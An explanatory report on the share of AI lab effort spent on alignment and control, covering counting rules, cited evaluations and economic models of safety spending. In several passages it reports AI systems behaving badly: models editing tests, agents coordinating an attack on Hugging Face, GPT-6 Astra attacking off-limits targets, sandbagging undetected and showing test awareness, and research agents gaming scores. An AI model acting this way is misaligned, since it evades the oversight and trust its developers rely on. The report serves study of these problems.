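# How much AI development effort goes to alignment and control, and how well researchers understand the problem

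## What counts as safety effort and how a share is measured

A company that develops advanced artificial intelligence has limited computer chips, money and skilled people. It uses most of them to make its systems more capable and to run them for customers. A smaller share goes to safety, which in this field mainly means ensuring that the systems do what their developers intend and that people can stop them if they don't. How large that share is, and how large it should be, has become a public question as the systems have grown more powerful.

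Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on some measure. The resulting behaviour fits that measure but may not be what the developers wanted. This mismatch usually does little harm when the model only answers questions, but it can do a great deal when the model is an agent, meaning a system that acts on its own, for instance by running code or sending messages. Many people in AI therefore argue that a growing share of development work has to go to safety. Checking whether it does requires deciding which work counts as safety work and what total to measure it against.

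### Alignment, control and capability research

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. For example, a model that is rewarded in training whenever its code passes a set of tests can learn to edit the tests. An alignment researcher might build a few hundred tasks in which this cheating is easy, measure how often the model cheats, and change the training until the model reports that it failed instead of cheating.

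Control consists of measures that prevent serious harm from a system even if its goals are not the intended ones. *AI Control*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes alignment as aiming for agents that do not attempt undesirable behaviour, and control as making sure that an agent which does attempt it fails. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes the two by timing, with alignment preventing a divergence of goals by design and control dealing with the consequences afterwards.

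In a typical control task, researchers instruct an agent to spoil an experiment or hide a flaw in a company's code, let it work in a sealed copy of the company's systems, and count how many attempts the monitoring catches. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) include this test among the measurements they want companies to make, but they note that a high catch rate is no evidence of whether an agent would attempt sabotage unprompted.

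Capability research aims to make AI systems more able. For example, a researcher might train two small models on different mixtures of text and code, check which one solves more programming problems for the same compute (the processing power used to train, study and run AI systems), and recommend the better mixture for the next large model.

In this report, safety work means alignment and control. Some tasks serve both. For example, testing whether a model behaves worse when nothing suggests it is being tested helps researchers adjust its training and design its monitoring. Many sources define safety more broadly. Chan and colleagues refer to "safety and security research", and other counts include work against customer misuse or bias. A broader definition gives a larger figure for the same amount of alignment and control work.

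A harder problem is that a lot of work makes a system both safer and more capable. Training from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. This is alignment work because it brings the model's behaviour closer to what people asked for, though it can also fail as alignment because raters reward what looks right to them, so a model may learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones. The same procedure turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, as it did with ChatGPT, and this is a large part of what customers pay for. An engineer who improves the procedure is therefore doing both safety work and capability research, and there is no obviously right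 way to divide her time between the two.

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety work also makes systems more capable. It matters both in economic models of the problem and for enforcement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects a regulator to find it very hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. Companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does, and "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities".

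### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People who write about the safety share often conflate three claims: that the share should rise as systems grow more capable, that it is rising, and that many leading researchers understand the problem poorly. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Whether the share should rise depends on how danger grows with capability and how much extra safety work would help. If more capable systems are better at getting around safeguards, and research can help prevent this, the case for a larger share is strong. The case is weaker if additional safety researchers would add almost nothing to what existing ones have found, however great the danger. Finding out whether the share is rising requires measuring the same quantity by the same rule on at least two dates. The claim about researchers concerns what people know and believe, so the evidence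 for it has to come from surveys, interviews and researchers' own writing.

The share a company spends on safety doesn't reliably indicate how well its researchers understand the danger. A company may spend little because its researchers don't understand the danger, but one whose staff understood it perfectly might still spend little for fear that a rival would overtake it. The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as an embarrassing incident or customers who want more reliable products.

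### What "poorly understood" can mean

The claim about researchers is also ambiguous. It could mean that they don't know the concepts. A specialist in image recognition, for example, may never have heard the term "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. A survey can test for this fairly well if it asks about the idea as well as the term.

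Another researcher can define the term, has read the arguments, and thinks ordinary engineering will solve the problem. Her critics would say that she knows the concepts but underestimates the difficulty. This is much harder to show, because it presupposes a correct view of how difficult alignment is, which is what she and her critics disagree about. A survey in which most respondents expect alignment to be easy is evidence of poor understanding only for someone who already has good reason to think it is hard.

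A problem can also be poorly understood in the sense that nobody has a solution yet. A neurologist can know everything that anyone knows about Alzheimer's disease and still be unable to cure it. Even the best-informed alignment researchers may understand their problem poorly in this sense, and they may well admit it.

These readings have different consequences for the safety share. If people lack the concepts, teaching them takes hardly any compute. If they are underestimating the problem, evidence will correct that, for example a demonstration that a model deceived its developers in a realistic setting. The need for more research is most direct if the solution is missing, but extra resources help only as long as researchers have promising things to try.

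### A share of what?

Effort has at least five measures: compute, money, staff, papers and calendar time. Compute is the easiest to do sums with. Imagine a laboratory with 1,000 units of it, which uses 450 to serve customers, 500 for capability research and 50 for safety. (The economist Li Gan starts from the same proportions in his model of an AI company: Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes 45%, 50% and 5%.)

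Safety gets 50 of the laboratory's 1,000 units of compute, which is 5% of all compute and about 9% of the 550 units that go to research. Both figures are correct, so critics of the laboratory can cite the lower one while its press office cites the higher.

Now let the laboratory grow. Its total compute doubles to 2,000 units and its safety compute grows by half, to 75. The safety team has more chips than it ever had, and its share of the whole has dropped to 3.75%. It would have needed 100 units just to stay at 5%, since, as Gan notes, a constant share of a growing stock is a growing amount. What happens to safety's share of *research* compute depends on where the rest of the new chips went:

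| | At the start | Customer compute doubles | Capability research stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 450 | 900 | 1,425 |
| Capability research | 500 | 1,025 | 500 |
| Safety | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Safety as a share of all compute | 5% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Safety as a share of research compute | 9.1% | 6.8% | 13.0% |

If capability research doesn't grow, safety's share of all compute falls by a quarter while its share of research compute rises by more than two fifths. Research compute is the better denominator for judging whether safety research is keeping pace with capability research. It is a poor denominator for control, because much of control happens while systems are running. The AI Futures Project notes that some approaches to safety need large amounts of compute at that stage, for example to improve monitoring. Suppose 20 of the laboratory's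 original 450 customer units run a monitor that checks what its agents do. Counting the monitor as safety raises safety's share of all compute from 5% to 7%, but its share of research compute stays at 9% because monitoring a product isn't research.

What is counted in the numerator can change the share even more. Suppose 60 of the 500 capability units go to training from human feedback. If the laboratory counts all of that as capability work, safety has 9% of research compute. For the same work, the share is about 15% if those units are split evenly between capability and safety, and 20% if they all count as safety.

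Real companies also have to choose a counting rule. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with compute allocation as one of its three measurements. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that safety took about 6% of the company's research compute in a sample week. Anthropic had classed compute that served safety and capability equally as capability compute, according to the same report. That rule makes the 6% a conservative figure, although Gan adds that it rests on best-effort labels. Ghaffary, covering the same release for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave a range beginning at 6% of "computing resources" for "safety monitoring". Monitoring is only one kind of safety work,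 and research compute is only part of a company's compute. In the invented laboratory, 6% of research compute would be 3.3% of total compute.

### Compute, money, staff, papers and time

Companies already track compute closely because they have to plan and pay for it, according to Chan and colleagues, but classifying it as safety work is difficult. The categories that Chan and colleagues propose follow the stages of the work: several stages of training, evaluation, experimentation, running models inside the company, and deploying them outside it. An experiment on sabotage and an experiment on faster learning both fall under "experimentation", so measuring the safety share requires a further label on every job. Company accounts may not include that label. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement describes compute that the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual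 workload".

Measuring effort in money allows chips and salaries to be added together. Suppose compute makes up 80% of the invented laboratory's research budget and salaries the other 20%, and that 30 of its 200 researchers, all on equal pay, work on safety. With 9% of the research compute and 15% of the researchers, safety then has about 10% of the research money. However, this share can change when prices do. If chips became half as expensive, it would rise to 11%, even with the same people running the same experiments.

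Staff effort is usually measured in full-time equivalents, where one unit is one person's full-time work or part-time work that adds up to it. Chan and colleagues would count researchers team by team, leaving out business and legal staff and those who build products on top of existing models. This choice matters as much as the one between all compute and research compute. If the laboratory has 1,000 employees, its 30 safety researchers are 15% of research staff but 3% of all staff. Team membership is also only a rough guide to what people work on. Chan and colleagues suggest software that logs how researchers divide their time, but concede that it would raise privacy concerns and miss thinking done away from a screen.

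Another reason headcount is becoming less meaningful is that it leaves out AI agents. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. As agents take over more of the research, compute becomes a measure of labour as well as of equipment.

Outsiders can count a company's papers without its help, but the count is probably the weakest guide to its priorities. Companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If the invented laboratory publishes 20 safety papers and 20 others, and keeps its most valuable capability results secret, half of its published papers are about safety, but that share leaves out the secret work. A company that also publishes many papers on biology or weather forecasting will show a low safety share for a reason unrelated to its main models.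 A simple count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a study that took ten people a year.

Calendar time, unlike the other inputs, isn't divided between safety and capability. The relevant measure is how many months researchers have with systems of a given ability before more able ones arrive. Chips can't fully replace those months. In his baseline, Gan assumes that half of the ordinary rate of safety learning would continue with no dedicated compute, for example because a company learns from studying the models it has already deployed. A laboratory can therefore help safety without giving it more compute. Suppose it moves 250 of its 500 units of capability compute to serving customers and keeps the new proportions as it grows. Safety still has 5% of all compute, but in Gan's scenario, halving the capability share stretches the takeoff period (the months between AI that fully automates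 coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything) from 18 months to about 22. Safety researchers get about four more months to learn, but people are also exposed for longer to any dangers from the systems at each stage.

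## Why safety work might have to grow as systems grow more capable

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made some of the best-known statements that safety has to gain on capability. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* described how it would approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". In the same paragraph it rejected a sharp division between the two, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

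In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company keeps a model from doing dangerous things. Altman replied that "there will come a point where that's mostly what we think about" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He meant safety "broadly defined", including technical alignment, the economic effects of AI and attempts by foreign states to steal the model. Later in the interview he said that losing control of an AI was not his top worry at the time.

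Neither statement is directly about the share of effort that goes to safety. OpenAI's ratio compares progress, which depends on both the amount of work and its productivity. If safety research became twice as productive and capability research didn't, the ratio would double even if staffing stayed the same. Altman was predicting what a whole company would think about, under a definition of safety much wider than alignment and control. A critic in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* also doubted early on that OpenAI would act on its words, comparing the 2023 statement to an oil company that carries on as normal while planning to do an amazing job at some indefinite point in the future.

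### Four arguments for more safety work

The simplest argument is that failures do more harm as systems grow more capable. The expected harm from a system is roughly the number of tasks it does, times the chance that a task goes badly wrong, times the damage when one does. An agent with access to a company's payments, for example, can misread a request and send money to a stranger. If the damage per failure and the number of tasks both rise tenfold, the failure rate has to fall to a hundredth of its old level just to keep expected harm constant. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, says that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the risk that people accept from nuclear reactors, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Systems therefore have to become more reliable, but safety work has to grow only if greater capability doesn't bring that reliability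 by itself. It might bring some, since a more capable model also misreads fewer requests.

Another argument is that people can check less of what systems do as they grow more capable. Much alignment work relies on a person judging an output, and hardly anyone can check a ten-thousand-line code change in an afternoon. There is also more to check. Until June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. When people can't judge the work, training from human feedback becomes unreliable, and developers need other ways to supervise the model. Research on how to do this for models smarter than people is called "scalable oversight", which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*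 (2026) presents as one of two pressing questions for the field. The argument assumes that checking gets harder faster than the tools for it improve.

Some new kinds of failure may also appear only as models become more capable. For example, a model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests, a problem that developers would not have found by studying an older model that couldn't tell the difference. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects such problems especially when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will then be able to do a radically wider range of things, including hiding what they have done. Capable agents can also cause problems when they work together. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

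New failures in more capable systems increase the workload only if old fixes fail to carry over to those systems. If most fixes do carry over, each new failure adds to a list of unsolved problems that is otherwise getting shorter. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones.

The last argument is that faster progress leaves researchers less time to fix faults in each new model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay for OpenAI that he strongly expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, where AI systems increasingly drive their own development. If researchers needed six months to find, fix and retest a fault in a new type of model, and new types arrived once a year, they would finish six months before the next one. If new types arrived every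 four months, the next one would be in use before they had fixed the fault in the last. The developer could put more people and compute on the fault, or delay the next model. Pachocki hopes that companies will voluntarily slow down, and he also wants mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

This argument requires AI to speed up capability research more than safety research. If it sped up both equally, the six months would shrink too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. It points out that feedback on capability is easier to get, whereas some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

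### Why some researchers expect less difficulty

Several alignment researchers have become less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that he quit his job because there was "no point" doing more speculative alignment work.

One of Garriga-Alonso's reasons is that models learn human values from human text. In the 2010s the leading approach was to let a system learn by trial and error in a simulation. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself, and it wasn't clear how a system like that would ever learn what people care about. Today's language models start by learning to predict vast amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks this leaves them understanding human values "fairly innately". That is a good reason to think alignment starts from an easier position than people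 feared, but a weaker reason to expect no new failures later, because a model can understand what people want without acting on it. Amodei agrees that models inherit humanlike motivations from this training, and he still puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, likewise thinks developers can improve safeguards step by step along with their models. They can practise on "model organisms", test settings where researchers deliberately produce misbehaviour in a real model and try out remedies.

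If they are right, safety work can respond to failures as they appear instead of having to anticipate all of them. But iterating takes calendar time, so it helps less if AI makes new models arrive faster. It also works only if each failure is survivable. Leike himself says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

Another reply is that AI can do much of the safety work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is optimistic about using aligned but weaker models to monitor stronger ones, particularly because he finds current models more aligned than he expected. He has cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

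That estimate matters for the safety share because it limits what more alignment research could achieve. The research can remove up to 45 percentage points of risk if the risk without further progress is 45%, but at most six if that risk is 6%. A 6% risk of extinction would still justify a great deal of work, provided the work reduces it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks it does. He calls risk "very elastic to how much people try", and has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

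In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist and alignment researcher Boaz Barak writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. He still wants more safety work because the improvement doesn't match the higher stakes. Models still lie, give in to hostile prompts and exploit flaws in how developers score them, and they are far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. The graphs are "fake" because he drew them from intuition.

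Barak disagrees with those who think current alignment is good enough to leave the rest to an automated researcher. He thinks the field needs many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, along with ways of turning more compute into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what users intend. In his view, AI can assist, but companies will keep deploying it where more is at stake while everyone waits for it to solve the problem.

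Barak does see models' ability to monitor other models as a very encouraging sign. He thinks it has let alignment keep improving even though systems have arguably passed the point where people could supervise them reliably. This monitoring works only if the models don't scheme or collude. Barak was writing in early 2026, before hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

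### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the same evaluations on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows a partial test of these views. In one evaluation, the models used realistic office software such as email, web browsers and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or data leaks, fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra.

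| OpenAI's evaluations | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks on an off-limits target during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Severe flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Simulated coding tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

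Users will notice a smaller improvement than the one in the headline figures. By default, their agents receive a written policy on when to stop and ask for approval. Under that policy, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Just showing Sol the policy cut its misaligned outcomes by more than half, so some safety work evidently takes little effort.

For the coding simulation, OpenAI replayed its own employees' past tasks and had each model write the final turn. Severe flags mark behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 severe flags, about half of Sol's 73. But if the number of tasks tripled, Astra would receive 102 at the same rate, so total harm could rise even though each task is safer, as Barak argues. Tripling is plausible, since the ratio of agent to human work in OpenAI's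 research organisation more than tripled in one summer.

Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubts that the improvement is very deep. Transformer reports that he isn't encouraged to see specific misbehaviours drop to about zero, because that looks to him like "papering over specific problems". But OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target the hacking test, and that it built two other tests after training had finished. This is some evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

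Evidence from outside the company is less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult hacking problems in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning showed so much awareness of testing that Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

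Developers monitor the chain of thought that models like Astra write before they act for signs of misbehaviour, but this reasoning has become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded. Astra can also do more without written reasoning. AISI found that it could solve maths problems without it that would take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times Sol's limit, according to Transformer. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which may limit the danger to tasks it can do without much reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, is nevertheless "deeply worried" by the trend because he sees no good substitute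 for monitoring the chain of thought.

Reading a model's chain of thought became a less effective way to supervise it as models grew more capable. OpenAI is still investigating why, but it found that Astra's control over its chain of thought was correlated with its ability to work without one, which suggests a link to capability. The change creates more safety work. Researchers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on reading its reasoning, and control takes more compute because OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, "with significant compute cost". At the launch, Pachocki promised to withhold scaling if monitorability fell "beyond a certain level", but did not specify the level.

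Two models from one company aren't enough to tell whether alignment or the means of checking it will change faster. But the evidence from Astra suggests that iteration works on failures developers can see, and that they shouldn't count on always seeing them.

### Can AI do the safety work?

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment is "bottlenecked by human researchers", with more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their AI agents outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false).

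For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five public benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the safety gap that the method closed:

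(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps scores 43%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%, and a method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero. Chen and colleagues threw out methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from training the model on a stronger model's answers.

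Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers (28 across the whole study) had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

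Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is an early example of a weaker model aligning a stronger one. The result is impressive for such a small effort, but Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

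The paper's title, which includes "well-characterized" and omits "reliably", is more accurate than the title of the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Every task in the main study came with a benchmark, and without one the agents have nothing to optimise. Even with benchmarks, a monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

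In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that where research has no such score, agents could produce alignment work that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. A developer who wrongly believes that alignment has succeeded will probably release the next model, when they could have held it back if they had known of the failure.

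If agents do take over most safety work, the total amount of that work can rise while the human share falls. In the invented laboratory described earlier, 30 of the 200 researchers work on safety. If all 200 used agents at OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, the safety team's daily output would rise from 30 workdays to 123, and people would do only 24% of them. The laboratory could then move ten people out of safety and, at the same ratio, still get 82 workdays a day from the remaining 20, so a smaller safety team does not prove that safety effort has fallen.

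The capability researchers have agents too, so safety still accounts for 15% of all workdays. But an agent's day on safety may be worth less than its day on capability, because safety results are harder to check. If it is worth half as much (an invented figure, though Chen and colleagues' point about feedback suggests the direction), safety's share of useful work drops to about 10%. The laboratory would then need 44 of its 200 researchers on safety to get back to 15%. Better AI tools can thus raise the share of people a company needs on safety, even as each of them gets far more done.

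Some of the work may also be hard to hand over to AI agents. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The search is the cheap part, since an agent costs roughly $4 an hour and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The amount of safety research that a company can trust may then depend on how many of its people can tell whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

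## What economic models say the share should be

The arguments for more safety work are about which way safety's share should move, and economists have tried to work out how far. Some use growth models to ask how much a society should spend on staying alive as it grows richer. Li Gan, whose model of an AI company supplied the proportions for the invented laboratory, asks how one company should divide its compute. The results conflict on timing, because safety's share can rise indefinitely in the growth models but should start high and fall in Gan's.

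### Why a richer society might spend more on safety

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares research to Russian roulette in *Life and Growth* (2013), a working paper that became a journal article in 2016. Each generation in his simplest model either does research or stops. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the whole generation. A generation that stops keeps its present consumption, c, and runs no risk. To a close approximation, research is worth the risk if

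g > π/(1 − π) × v(c)

where v(c) is the value of being alive for a period, divided by what people consume in that period. Jones assumes that people's utility is ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and ū is a constant that makes life worth living. It follows that

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

If γ is 2, this is ū·c − 1. Suppose v is 5 today, so ū·c is 6. If consumption doubles, v rises to 11. A generation that can gain 2% from research should accept a risk of up to 0.4% when v is 5, but only 0.18% when v is 11. The research is just as dangerous as before, but the richer generation gains much less from another 2% and would still lose everything by dying.

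If γ is 1 or more, v keeps rising, so a society facing a fixed risk does best to stop research eventually. If γ is below 1, v doesn't keep rising, and research can continue forever if the gains are large enough compared with the risk.

Jones's fuller model divides scientists between research that saves lives and research that raises consumption. Over time, each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, which favours safety research. But as life-saving technology improves, fewer deaths remain to prevent, which favours consumption research. How fast deaths fall depends on β, the percentage by which the death rate drops when people buy 1% more life-saving goods. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of life rises faster than deaths fall and the best safety share rises towards 100%; if γ is smaller, the best share falls towards zero.

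Growth therefore justifies a larger safety share only if γ is high enough. Jones's estimates of β run from 0.10 to 0.29, which puts the threshold for γ at no more than about 1.3. Estimates of γ from research on asset prices and labour supply are often above 1.5, and two studies that tracked the value of life over time found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of 2. Other evidence suggests a γ below 1. Health's share of US research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, but Jones accepts that this could have other causes.

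His β comes from medicine, where researchers can compare health spending with deaths over decades. Nobody has similar data on how much extra alignment research lowers the risk from AI. The argument for an ever-growing share depends on the condition γ > 1 + β, but the model doesn't establish whether AI satisfies it.

In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this approach from individual deaths to the end of civilisation. In his model, as Gan describes it, scientists work either on consumption or on adding to a stock of safety technology. Safety again receives more as society grows richer, provided the value of extra consumption falls quickly. Aschenbrenner concluded that stagnation is risky and that growth leads to safety.

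Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, explain why faster growth might reduce danger. They distinguish two kinds of risk, which combine into a hazard (the chance per period of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet):

hazard = state risk + transition risk × speed of progress

State risk comes from having a dangerous technology at all, such as a stock of nuclear weapons, while transition risk comes from each step forward. Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage where state risk is 1% a year. The total state risk is about 18% if the stage lasts 20 years, and about 10% if progress is twice as fast. Transition risk is the same at either speed, because the society takes the same steps. Growth also makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the result can be an "existential risk Kuznets curve", where risk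 rises with development and later falls, and faster growth makes the fall come sooner.

Halving the time spent at the peak of the curve halves the hazard accumulated there, however high the peak is. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that this argument probably breaks down if the peak is high enough, but a high peak alone doesn't defeat it. The argument does fail if going faster raises the peak, which could easily happen with AI because faster progress leaves researchers less time to fix each new model.

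### How much Jones would spend on AI risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or about 5% of GDP. For comparison, he calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

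The 5% is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If the money only halved the risk, the limit would be 2.5%. Jones's full model accounts for how well spending works. In most of his scenarios, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even when he gives no weight to future generations.

Some of his scenarios give far higher figures. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, a post on an investment blog, reports that in these scenarios spending should be 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half of Jones's main assumption, 5.9% if safety measures remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if future generations count. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

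The lower end of this range doesn't depend on an unusual ethical view. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, even without the longtermist argument that preventing them matters mainly for the sake of future generations.

However, Jones's estimate is a share of GDP, which is different from a safety share in the sense used here. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, and his calculation doesn't specify who should spend it or on what. The dangers he considers include people using AI to engineer a deadly virus, so the money could go to vaccines as well as alignment. His estimate supports spending a lot on reducing the risk, but a company deciding how to divide its chips needs a different model.

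### How safety compute reduces danger in Gan's model

Gan's model covers the 18-month takeoff, in which capability, F, rises from 0 (AI that fully automates coding) to 1 (AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything). The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. At full speed, the company keeps the invented laboratory's original shares: 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. A regulator who can set these shares tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe without too much loss to customers and without delaying any capability by more than 12 months.

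The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state risk at a given capability, and k(F) is the risk added by each unit of capability gained, which Gan calls step risk. This part of the formula follows Trammell and Aschenbrenner. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both kinds of risk. Every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard from then on.

Knowledge grows each month by σ·y(s), where σ is 0.0861, s is the safety share and

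y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/5%)

The first half represents what the company learns without dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling that part of safety learning takes four times the original share of compute.

Suppose the company raises safety from 5% to 10% of compute. Then y rises from 1 to ½ + ½√2, or about 1.21, so the company learns about 21% faster. After 18 months it has 1.87 units of knowledge instead of 1.55, and the factor that scales the hazard, e^(−S), is 0.15 instead of 0.21. Doubling safety compute therefore cuts the hazard at that point by a little over a quarter. It cuts the total hazard over the 18 months by less, because the extra knowledge takes time to build up.

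To get the probability of catastrophe, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the sum is H, the probability is 1 − e^(−H). The table shows what happens when customers give up compute for safety and capability research keeps its 50%:

| Constant safety share | Value that customers lose during takeoff | Factor on the hazard at month 18 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0.21 | 75% |
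| 14.8% | 11.5% | 0.12 | 58% |
| 30.7% | 34.5% | 0.07 | 41% |
| 45.7% | 69.1% | 0.04 | 31% |

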